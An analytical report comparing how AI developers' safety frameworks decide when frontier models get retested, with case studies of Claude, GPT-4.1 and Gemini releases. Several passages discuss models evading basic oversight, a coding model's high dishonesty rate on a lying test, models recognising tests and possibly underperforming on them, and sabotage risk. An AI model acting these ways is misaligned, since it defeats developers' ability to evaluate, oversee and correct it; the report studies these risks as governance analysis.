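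Version 3.0 also did not specify which earlier model to use for comparison, so small gains could have accumulated without a test. Version 3.1 fixed this by making the last fully assessed checkpoint the baseline, but this helps only if staff measure the right skill.

The rule for later model versions does not cover a released model that becomes more capable because people find better ways to use it. Google monitors its models after release and may test them again, but under this rule staff assess whether capability has materially increased only when there is a new version of the model. The three-month interval in version 1.0 of the framework might have caught some of these gains.

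Google also does not name anyone to decide what is material. In version 2.0, it listed three internal councils that might review response plans, but did not say who would decide that a model needed testing. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer only to the "appropriate governance function". OpenAI, by contrast, gives unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the clearer process but criticised Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The same gap affects the trigger, because a finding of "no material change" can end the process before any of those people see the model.

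### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 introduced a second, lower set of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. They mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of "significant but not severe" harm. Google DeepMind explained in a note added to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that the purpose of these levels is to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

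There are two tracked levels. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of its own situation. A model reaches this level if Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones.

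Only the weapons level is new. Google had already used almost the same definition of stealth and situational awareness for a critical level in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but in version 3.0 it called that level illustrative and attached no rule for accepting the risk. Google has since renamed the level, which moved it to a lower tier but gave it practical consequences.

When a model reaches the weapons level, Google must develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. A governance body must find that risk acceptable before an external release. Unlike at the critical level, Google does not require a safety case or recommend a particular security standard, because the response is meant to be proportionate to the lower level of harm. For stealth and situational awareness, Google must also repeat the risk assessment periodically and cover high-risk uses inside the company. If Google judges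 the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous, it can accept the risk without showing that safeguards have reduced it.

A tracked level can make a smaller improvement count as material, although it does not add a date or an event that starts a full assessment. Suppose that a weapons test has a tracked level at 50, an alert threshold at 65 and a critical level at 80, and that an update moves a model from 45 to 55. Under version 3.0, the update crosses no line, and staff could reasonably decide that the earlier assessment still holds. Under version 3.1, Google would have accepted the earlier model because it was below both the tracked and critical levels. That reason no longer applies at 55, so the update should get a full assessment and, if the result stands, safeguards designed for the lower level of harm. Work on those safeguards would begin 25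 points below the critical level, instead of 15 points below it at the alert threshold.

Google sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a model can cross a tracked level unnoticed between assessments unless staff run shorter tests in the meantime. It is also unclear where the weapons level lies. As the GovAI post pointed out, Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice, and the stealth level is too vague for outsiders to tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

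### A cyber-heavy update under three versions

Suppose Google fully tests and releases a frontier model. Two months later, staff finish another round of post-training on the same base model, using a lot of new material on software security. The model's average score on general benchmarks rises from 70% to 71%, but the share of hard cyber challenges it can solve rises from 25% to 60%. Its effective compute, estimated from general performance, is 1.1 times the old level.

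Under version 1.0, the update falls far short of the sixfold trigger. If the three-month interval is counted from the last tests, the next round is due in a month, regardless of the scores. Google could release the update before then, but the cyber tests would still follow soon after.

Under version 2.0, the result depends on whether staff notice the cyber gain. An increase from 25% to 60% could well count as "exceptional", a term Google did not limit to general ability. But Google described no preliminary check that would reveal the increase. If nobody ran the cyber challenges, the update would not be tested until the next "regular" evaluation, which had no deadline.

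Version 3.1 requires a preliminary check. The update counts as a later version of the released model because they share a base, so staff compare it with the checkpoint that had the full assessment. Its origin and size are the same, and its general score has barely changed. Staff "may" then run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations, including automated cyber tests. If they do, they will probably find the gain and order a full assessment before release, sooner than version 1.0 required.

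The weakness is the order of the steps. Google describes the lighter tests as a way to decide whether a material change undermines its earlier conclusion about risk, so staff who see only a one-point general gain may decide that there is no material change and never run the cyber tests. A coding benchmark might alert them. Google's staff have also sometimes done more than the framework requires. They ran limited extra weapons tests on the final Gemini 3 Pro after finding no material change from an earlier version.

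A tracked level for cyberattacks would give staff another threshold to check and a reason to run the cyber tests on an update like this one. Google had not adopted one by October 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed weapons and loss-of-control risks against both tracked and critical levels but cyber risk against only the critical level. A simpler fix would be to replace "may" with "will" and run the automated tests in every risk area after each round of post-training, before anyone decides whether the change is material.

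## 2025 to 2026: the triggers of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, shortly before or at a deadline they had accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They were among the sixteen companies that made voluntary commitments there. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* cites the commitments in its first section, and Microsoft described them as the origin of its framework. METR compared three companies' policies in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025.

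The companies had the same deadline but adopted different rules. Only Microsoft began with a fixed interval between tests, and it has since dropped that interval for its more demanding tests. xAI began without one but now promises a full assessment every year.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) uses a light test, called a "leading indicator assessment", to decide which models need a more demanding one. The light test measures six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, tool use and advanced software engineering, that Microsoft regards as precursors to dangerous ones. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a "deeper capability assessment", in which testers look directly for dangerous abilities and fine-tune the model or give it tools to find out how much it can do.

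In the first version, the light test covered any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Staff had to run the test during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, then at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Once a model had gone through the deeper assessment, staff had to repeat that assessment at least every six months too. This was the kind of maximum interval that Zach Stein-Perlman had wanted Anthropic to set.

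The trigger for moving from the light test to the deeper assessment was less reliable. Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. If "frontier" meant the best models in the industry, a model that only equalled them would not qualify for the deeper assessment, even if those models had already been found dangerous by their developers. A company that stayed slightly behind its competitors might never have a model that qualified.

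In the February 2026 version of its framework, Microsoft changed which models it tests and when it repeats the tests. The light test now applies to any model that counts as a frontier model under laws such as the EU's AI Act and the AI safety laws of California and New York. Staff also run it after pretraining and post-training are both complete. The 2025 rule could cover a small model if staff expected it to be unusually capable, but that expectation alone is no longer enough.

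The new version also covers models that Microsoft fine-tunes heavily, whether it built them or another company did. "Heavily" means using more than a third as much compute as went into the base model. When Microsoft doesn't know how much compute another company used, it sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This default can be much stricter than the ordinary one-third rule. If the other company had actually used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the ordinary threshold would be 10²⁶, thirty times the default. Still, only substantial retraining would meet either threshold. Davidson and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model to use tools took roughly 0.1% of training compute, and the one-third rule requires more than 300 times as much.

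The bigger change is that, after the first deeper assessment, Microsoft now repeats it only if there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile". Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model and significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability. If Microsoft fully assessed a model in January, released it and left it unchanged for eighteen months, the 2025 rule would have required it to repeat the deeper assessment three times. The 2026 rule may not require any repeats, although it still requires the light test every six months.

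According to the change log, Microsoft made this change "to align with emerging industry standards", but it did not identify those standards. OpenAI and Google had both dropped their fixed triggers a year earlier, while Anthropic kept a six-month condition until late February 2026. Microsoft's explanation suggests that when one company loosens its rule, others can treat that as a reason to do the same.

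Microsoft's framework is unclear about what happens if the six-monthly light test shows that better tools have made an unchanged model more capable. Microsoft sends any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" to a deeper assessment, but elsewhere it limits repeat assessments to material changes in risk, and its examples involve changes to the model or to customers' access. The 2026 version also no longer defines "frontier capabilities".

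Like Google's check for material changes, Microsoft's light test measures general ability and can miss a gain in one dangerous skill. Microsoft plans to replace it with more direct measures of dangerous capabilities as the science improves. For now, it chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. Scores can still rise when models improve, but staff have to replace the benchmarks as they do, which makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one.

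Microsoft's light test begins during pretraining, so it can cover a model the company never releases. But Microsoft has no separate rule for models used only by its own staff, and the repeat rule refers to changes in a "deployed" model without specifying whether internal use counts as deployment.

### Amazon

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, Amazon promised to evaluate new frontier models during training and before deployment, and to re-evaluate deployed models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". In a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, Amazon restated the rule with "materially" in place of "meaningfully". Neither version gives a numerical threshold or specifies a model for comparison.

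The word "could" makes Amazon's rule stricter than it first appears, because Amazon has to test a major update that might improve the model even if nobody has measured an improvement. Google requires a full assessment only if its staff judge that a later version has materially improved.

But the update also has to be "major", and Amazon does not say who decides whether it is. Without a comparison model, a series of minor updates could add up to a large change without being tested. The phrase "underlying capabilities" may also exclude a new tool or scaffold that makes a model more useful without changing its weights.

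Amazon describes its evaluations as "ongoing" but sets no interval, so an unchanged model has no scheduled retest. Each new frontier model, however, must have a "maximal capability evaluation", meant to find the limit of its capabilities, and a separate evaluation of its safeguards before deployment. The main text of Amazon's framework does not define "frontier model", and neither does OpenAI's framework.

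Testing during training can show that a model is dangerous before anyone outside Amazon uses it. If the model has crossed a threshold, Amazon's framework requires the company to add safeguards and protect the weights before deploying it. The framework has no separate test or approval for use by Amazon's own staff.

### Meta

Meta's first framework had the same weakness as Microsoft's. It defined frontier AI as models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a model that only matched a dangerous rival model could fall outside the definition.

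Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on 7 April 2026, closes this gap. A new or substantially modified model is now in scope if it is reasonably likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or than the most advanced models anywhere, in any of three risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. It is also in scope if it is likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The framework also covers any highly capable general-purpose model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

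Meta makes the comparison within each risk area, so it can count a gain in cyber skills that Microsoft's and Google's general benchmarks might miss. Meta's compute rule also includes post-training compute, which Microsoft's original 10²⁶ threshold excluded.

Meta ties its main trigger to a document, the "preparedness report", which sets out a model's test results, safeguards and remaining risks. It promises one for each closed or open release of a frontier model, "as appropriate", in these circumstances:

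- Meta has pretrained a new model from scratch.
- An update uses substantially more compute than the last version with a published report, or the updated model has crossed a risk threshold.
- Significant changes materially increase a released model's capabilities in a risk area. Meta's examples include new tools, scaffolding, and the ability to handle images or speech.
- Meta considers a report appropriate for some other reason.

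The compute condition counts cumulative compute since the last reported version, so a series of small updates can meet it together even if no single update would. But Meta does not specify how large an increase is "substantial".

The capability condition has no such baseline. Under a separate rule, Meta presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves a model at the same risk threshold, even if it increases capabilities in a risk area. This presumption is reasonable for one small change to a model far below the threshold, but the framework does not require staff to add up the capability gains from several such changes.

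Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of Meta's Muse Spark model that coordinates several AI agents while working on an answer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that this version remained at the same risk thresholds as the original. As with OpenAI's o1, a trigger based on pretraining compute alone could have missed this change.

Meta's framework is more specific about how one test leads to another. For cyberattacks, testers start with simple hacking challenges in several categories and give the model ten attempts at each. If its success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and holds back the planned deployment until testers have tried harder, more realistic challenges. The first stage is fairly sensitive, because if every challenge in a category were equally difficult, a model with about a 13% chance of success per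 attempt could reach 75% within ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

Meta also has a rule for trials that give a small share of users a model before its general release. If the model is likely to be more capable in a risk area than those in earlier trials or releases, Meta must make a preliminary assessment before the trial. Without such a rule, developers that test only before a "release" could treat an early trial as exempt.

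Meta counts use by its own personnel as a type of deployment, so internal models that meet the definition are frontier AI. This use does not require a preparedness report, but Meta promises to assess the risks of internal use "regularly", a term it does not define, and to send summaries to the authorities where appropriate. Meta sets no interval for retesting released models, but it must update a report promptly when circumstances materially change its earlier assessment, such as after a major incident or a decision to publish the weights.

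Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous". The triggers support that description, since Meta's change log lists the criteria for reports and the reporting on internal use as additions. However, the response to a dangerous result has become less strict, changing from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical threshold.

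### xAI

xAI met the Seoul deadline with a draft. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) covered only "future models not currently in development", so it applied to none of the models that xAI had already released or was building. The company intended to test future models on a set of benchmarks before public deployment, and to put adequate safeguards in place before "broad internal or external deployment". It planned to publish an update within three months.

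xAI's update, the *Risk Management Framework* (2025), took six months and was dated 20 August. It covered current models and set two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. xAI set no interval for repeating tests and did not define a model change that would require new ones. It also removed the draft's reference to internal deployment.

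These limits apply to a model's behavior, which can stay the same while its capabilities grow. Suppose an update doubles a model's knowledge of virology, but the model still refuses 97% of restricted questions. It passes before and after the update, although anyone who got past its refusals would now get much more help. xAI also measured dual-use knowledge with public benchmarks, but it set no limits on those scores.

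The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reported that xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, the week after it published the framework. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%, above the framework's limit. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The framework allowed releases whose benefits outweighed the risk shown by a particular benchmark, so failing a test did not necessarily prevent a release, and xAI could argue that it had not broken its own rules. A later version of the post, in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, noted that xAI had not replied to the criticism.

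xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, kept both limits. It specified that reviews before deployment would include benchmark results and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also restored a rule for internal use, under which xAI would review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, "before extensive rollout". It did not define "extensive", so a model could be in use by a small team, including the people building its successor, before any review.

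The latest revision of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026. It commits xAI to a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. Between full assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, when a serious incident occurs, when a new use or integration materially increases risk, or when there is reason to believe that the case for accepting the risk has materially changed.

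These are sensible triggers, and the last resembles the condition Google added two months earlier. But xAI made the tests optional. Elsewhere in the document, it describes evaluations as a precondition for public release, which suggests that a new model needs some testing even if the full assessment isn't due. How much testing an updated version needs is unclear.

SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported in August that xAI, which had changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, had released its new flagship a month after the last one. If the company kept up that pace and did full assessments only at the yearly minimum, it could release eleven flagships between one full assessment and the next.

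The 2026 version of xAI's framework drops the two numerical limits and the promise to review internal models before extensive rollout. It replaces them with a broader condition that xAI will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This could cover internal models more fully than the old rule, but it does not specify when a review must happen.

### Naver and Magic

Two smaller developers kept numerical triggers. Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted the two figures from Google DeepMind's first framework, both of which Google has since abandoned. Naver's tests are due every three months, or sooner after a sixfold increase.

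Magic's trigger is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench. Once a model has passed 50%, a rise to 70% or 90% does not set off the trigger again. The benchmark tests programming, while the dangers Magic lists include potential help with biological weapons. For a company that builds coding models, programming skill may be a reasonable warning sign of general ability, but a model could improve at biology without improving much at code.

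### The rules side by side

The table includes the successive versions of each company's rule. "Light" and "deep" are Microsoft's two levels of testing, and a dash marks a point not covered here.

| Company and version | Models in scope | What calls for new tests or a new report | Repeat interval | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | expected frontier capabilities, or over 10²⁶ operations in pretraining | frontier capabilities in the light test | six months, light and deep | tested in training; no separate rule |
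| Microsoft, February 2026 | frontier models under applicable laws; heavily fine-tuned models | material change in a deployed model's risk | six months, light only | tested in training; no separate rule |
| Amazon, February 2025 | frontier models | new model; major update that could enhance capabilities | none | tested in training; no separate rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | models beyond the most advanced | no criteria for new reports | none | no internal-use reports |
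| Meta, April 2026 | more capable in a risk area, matching a known dangerous model, or at least 10²⁶ operations | new model; substantial extra compute; threshold crossed; material gain in a risk area | none | in scope; assessed "regularly" |
| xAI, February 2025 (draft) | future models only | public deployment | none | safeguards before broad use |
| xAI, August 2025 | current and future models | deployment | none | no separate rule |
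| xAI, December 2025 | current and future models | deployment | none | review before extensive rollout |
| xAI, June 2026 | frontier models | public release; optional smaller tests after updates or incidents | one year | risk must be acceptable before use |
| Naver | frontier systems | sixfold increase | three months | – |
| Magic | coding models | over 50% on LiveCodeBench | none | – |

The latest rules differ most when a company improves a released model without retraining it. For example, a developer might connect the model to a program that lets it run code and work for hours on a computer network, doubling its success at hacking challenges. Meta would have to produce a new report if it considered the gain material, since it lists scaffolding and tools as examples of changes that can cause one. Microsoft might notice the gain at its next six-monthly light test, though that test does not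 measure hacking directly. xAI could choose to run a smaller evaluation. Amazon might conclude that its rule did not apply because the model's underlying capabilities had not changed.

### Outside comparisons

For its December 2025 comparison, METR checked whether each policy had "concrete timelines outlining when and how often evaluations must be performed". It found them in nine of the twelve policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Naver and Magic, but not in those of xAI, NVIDIA (a chipmaker) or Cohere (a Canadian developer of language models for businesses).

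METR recorded only whether each policy had the element, not how strict it was. Amazon got the same mark as Microsoft, although Microsoft then required a deep assessment every six months and Amazon's policy specifies when to test but not how often. The marks are therefore better evidence that xAI lacked the element than of what the other companies' policies required.

Microsoft, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks since METR made that comparison. xAI would probably now get the mark for its yearly assessment. Microsoft would probably keep its mark because it still runs the light test every six months, so a yes-or-no score would not show that it no longer runs deep assessments every six months.

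The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives overall grades based on six areas of safety. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. These rankings cover far more than evaluation timing, so they can't show whether Meta's new triggers helped it or xAI's optional ones hurt it. The index came out in July, only weeks after xAI's latest framework took effect, so reviewers may have had little time to consider the change.

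## 2025: how the triggers were applied to named releases

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided that some of their new models did not need the same testing or reporting as their strongest ones. Anthropic judged that two Claude models had not improved enough to require a full assessment. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Google relied on tests of larger models when it released smaller ones.

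### Full assessments: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with an optional mode for reasoning at length, in February 2025. According to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic tested six snapshots of the model, from an early version with little fine-tuning to the final release. Two were "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Different snapshots did best in different areas, so Anthropic reported the highest score any of them achieved.

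The assessment included trials in which people attempted tasks that stood in for weapons work. Staff ran these trials on a snapshot of the model and did not repeat them on the final version, but they checked that the final version's automated scores fell within the snapshot's range. Anthropic concluded that the model belonged at ASL-2, the safety level it had given the Claude 3 models, though the trials had shown that the model helped participants somewhat. It warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3 protections, which it was still preparing.

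Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares both models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One team tested the models and reported the results, a second team critiqued the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards each model needed. Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks involved in acquiring a virus and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Several outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, so it applied them as a precaution and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

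When Anthropic explained these release decisions, it did not say which condition for "notably more capable" the models had met, or give an effective compute multiple. The six-month condition probably did not prompt the assessment of the Claude 4 models, because Anthropic had assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet only about three months earlier. More likely, either effective compute had grown at least fourfold or Anthropic chose to do more than its rule required.

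Both cards describe the policy as requiring comprehensive evaluations "prior to releasing frontier models". This is broader than the written trigger, which depended on how much a model had changed, and resembles the rule OpenAI adopted in April 2025. The broader wording makes little difference for models that got the full assessment anyway, but it would have mattered later in the year.

After the Opus 4 decision, critics pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it reached ASL-3, and argued that it had not done so. Anthropic's side replied that the current policy already contained the relevant thresholds for weapons and AI research, and that staff had tested Opus 4 against both before release.

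### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August, about two and a half months after Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) restates the two conditions and reports that the new model met neither of them relative to Opus 4. Anthropic therefore did not have to run new evaluations, but staff still ran automated tests to track progress and check their assumptions. They left out human trials, expert testing sessions, new tests by governments, one of two sets of AI research tasks and a survey about the model's use inside the company.

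| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Best speedup in training a language model | 2.99x | 2.84x |
| Best score on a reinforcement learning task | 0.625 | 0.425 |

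Most of the score differences are small and go in both directions, which supports Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement. On the software problems, the model stayed below 50% (21 problems), the score at which the test would no longer rule out the ability it was designed to detect.

The addendum reports that Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on the second virology task, but this score is misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, explains that Opus 4.1 scored lower because staff had not used a helpful-only version for that test. Some of the decline may therefore reflect refusals or other effects of safety training rather than weaker biology. Given the other results, the correction probably doesn't change the decision about Opus 4.1, but it shows that a quick, optional round of tests can understate how much a new model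 differs from the old one.

The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that Anthropic's finding had made the entire system card and testing process optional. Anthropic chose to publish the evidence for its decision on Opus 4.1, but its policy would also have allowed it to announce the finding without publishing any scores.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's decision about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, is harder to assess. Anthropic quoted the trigger in full and concluded that the model performed strongly on many evaluations but was not "notably more capable". In the same document, it reported "substantial capability improvements" over its earlier models in areas such as reasoning and mathematics.

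These statements are consistent, because the policy defined "notably" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a model can improve substantially with less than that. Anthropic did not publish how much effective compute had increased or name the comparison model for the trigger. At different points, it compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 was not a valid baseline under the policy because it had not had a comprehensive assessment.

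Whether Sonnet 4.5 met the trigger could have depended on whether it was compared with Sonnet 4 or Opus 4. Suppose Sonnet 4 had an effective compute of 1, Opus 4 had 2, and Sonnet 4.5 had 5. Sonnet 4.5 would then have five times the effective compute of Sonnet 4, which meets the trigger, but only 2.5 times that of Opus 4, which does not. Anthropic had assessed Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in the same round, and its policy did not specify which counted as the last model assessed.

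The six-month calendar condition is easier to check. Sonnet 4.5 came out a little over four months after the Claude 4 models, so the condition could have been met only if Anthropic counted from the start of the Claude 4 tests and those tests began before the end of March.

Anthropic ran automated tests on many snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, including helpful-only ones. The model scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the two long virology tasks, compared with previous bests of 0.85 and 0.75. It did slightly worse than Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on virology questions that included images, and matched Opus 4.1 on creative biology. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 ASL-3 protections, reasoning that a model that beat Opus 4.1 on many tests should have at least the same safeguards. It judged the model to be well below ASL-4, the level for helping state weapons programmes or fully automating the work of a junior AI researcher.

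Unlike the Opus 4 assessment, these tests did not include human trials or outside experts probing the model for weapons knowledge. The omission is significant because Anthropic's reasons in May for treating Opus 4 more cautiously than Sonnet 4 included the reactions of expert testers, which automated tests cannot provide.

Anthropic had a reasonable defence. Sonnet 4.5 was getting ASL-3 protections anyway, so human trials aimed at that level could only have confirmed that it needed them. The remaining question was whether the model might need ASL-4, and Anthropic believed that its models were "significantly far away" from that level for weapons. But it described its work on the ASL-4 weapons threat as preliminary. In discussing the creative biology test, it treated a score similar to those of earlier models as only weak evidence of safety, partly because of a "frog-boiling effect" in which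 small changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger thezvi raised a different concern, that the model was often aware of being tested. This awareness could explain part of its better behaviour even if the model was no safer, though thezvi thought it was not the main explanation. A model that recognises tests could also, in principle, hold back on a test of dangerous ability, and no trigger based on measured performance would catch it.

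In a pilot report on the risk that a model might deliberately sabotage its developer or others, Anthropic (2025) analysed Opus 4 and set conditions for extending the analysis to later models with similar capabilities and risks. Opus 4.1 met the conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October, did not. Anthropic therefore considered Sonnet 4.5 close enough to its predecessors to skip a comprehensive assessment, but too different from Opus 4 for the sabotage analysis to cover it.

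Both judgments can be right, because sabotage risk depends on a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. Anthropic described the new models' awareness of evaluations as a warning sign that future models might subvert its tests. It had also moved away from training methods that might discourage a model from revealing harmful intentions in its written reasoning. A rule based on a fourfold increase in effective compute does not account for either change.

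### Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 presents the tests as required by the Responsible Scaling Policy to choose the right safety level. Anthropic's explanation uses neither the word "voluntary" nor the "notably more capable" test. Because Haiku 4.5 belonged to a smaller class of model, staff set out to show that it did not need ASL-3 protections. They used only automated tests, and left out government testing because the model was "not considered a frontier model".

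The main comparison was with Sonnet 4, which had gone through the full process in May and come out at ASL-2. Overall, Haiku 4.5 did about as well or worse. It solved 36.6% of the hard software problems, against 36.7% for Sonnet 4, and 15 of 32 hacking challenges, against 22. The virology results were more uneven:

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
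| Long virology task 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Anthropic traced the higher score on the first task mainly to the part about designing genetic sequences. Haiku 4.5 had done very badly on the equivalent part of the second task, so Anthropic concluded that the model was not reliably good at such work and released it at ASL-2. This is a plausible reading of a mixed result, and readers can check it against the card's scores for each part.

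The wording of these cards does not reliably show how much testing the policy required. Anthropic described the tests of Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, as "mandated". It used the same word in the summary of the Sonnet 4.5 card, although that card also quotes the policy's line that "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic may have meant that it always had to choose a safety level for a new model, even when it did not have to run a comprehensive assessment.

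The word appears again in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did call a frontier model. The model came out in November, six months after Opus 4, so the calendar condition would have been met anyway. By then, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold without relying on subjective assessments, and at the launch it promised sabotage reports for later models.

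### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions to developers on 14 April 2025. It published no system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In *GPT-4.1*, published on launch day, the programmer Willison (2025) reported that the new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's existing models. OpenAI reported on its launch page that paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

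Whether the decision was justified depends on what "frontier" means, which OpenAI had not defined. If it means a company's most capable model, OpenAI had a good case, because it had already assessed a stronger model, the reasoning model o3, which it released with a system card two days later. But OpenAI did not have a good case if the term covers any model that improves on the company's released models in an important area, since GPT-4.1 was an advance for OpenAI in programming, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

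OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a day before it published version 2 of its framework, which contains the rule for frontier models. The triggers in the 2023 beta depended on how much a model had changed, so a model could meet them without being at the frontier. OpenAI's explanation therefore fits version 2 better than the beta, which was still in force when GPT-4.1 was released.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 at launch, but it may have evaluated the model without reporting the results. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, the technology news site VentureBeat reported some safety scores. The model scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals), behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.96 on a set of jailbreaks written by people. These scores measure how well the model's refusals hold up, not what it could do for someone who got past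 them.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Flash models

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about timing. Google released the model in March 2025, and on 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that it still had no model card. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and again in 2024 under a code of conduct agreed by the G7. In its statement to Fortune, Google did not say whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model, though it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

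Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro under its framework. A bilingual copy of the model's technical report, *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), lists the test areas as weapons, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive behaviour, and reports "a significant increase in some capabilities". According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), the preview version of 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical capability level.

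Google's framework at the time called for testing any model that could show an "exceptional" increase in capability. Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase as "significant", and the framework did not define the difference between the two words. This had no practical effect here, because Google also intended to test its most powerful models regularly, and 2.5 Pro was one of them.

Google argued that it could rely on its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Pro Preview had not reached any critical level and Flash was "less capable". This argument doesn't require measuring how much the model changed. It is sound if the smaller model is weaker at every dangerous skill, but a model that is weaker on average could still be stronger at one of them, as with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 on the first virology task.

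The card for 2.5 Flash doesn't include the evidence for the comparison with 2.5 Pro, the model whose tests Google was relying on. Its benchmark table covers an earlier preview of Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four models from other companies, but not 2.5 Pro. On graduate-level science questions, 2.5 Flash scored 82.8%, up from 60.1% for its predecessor.

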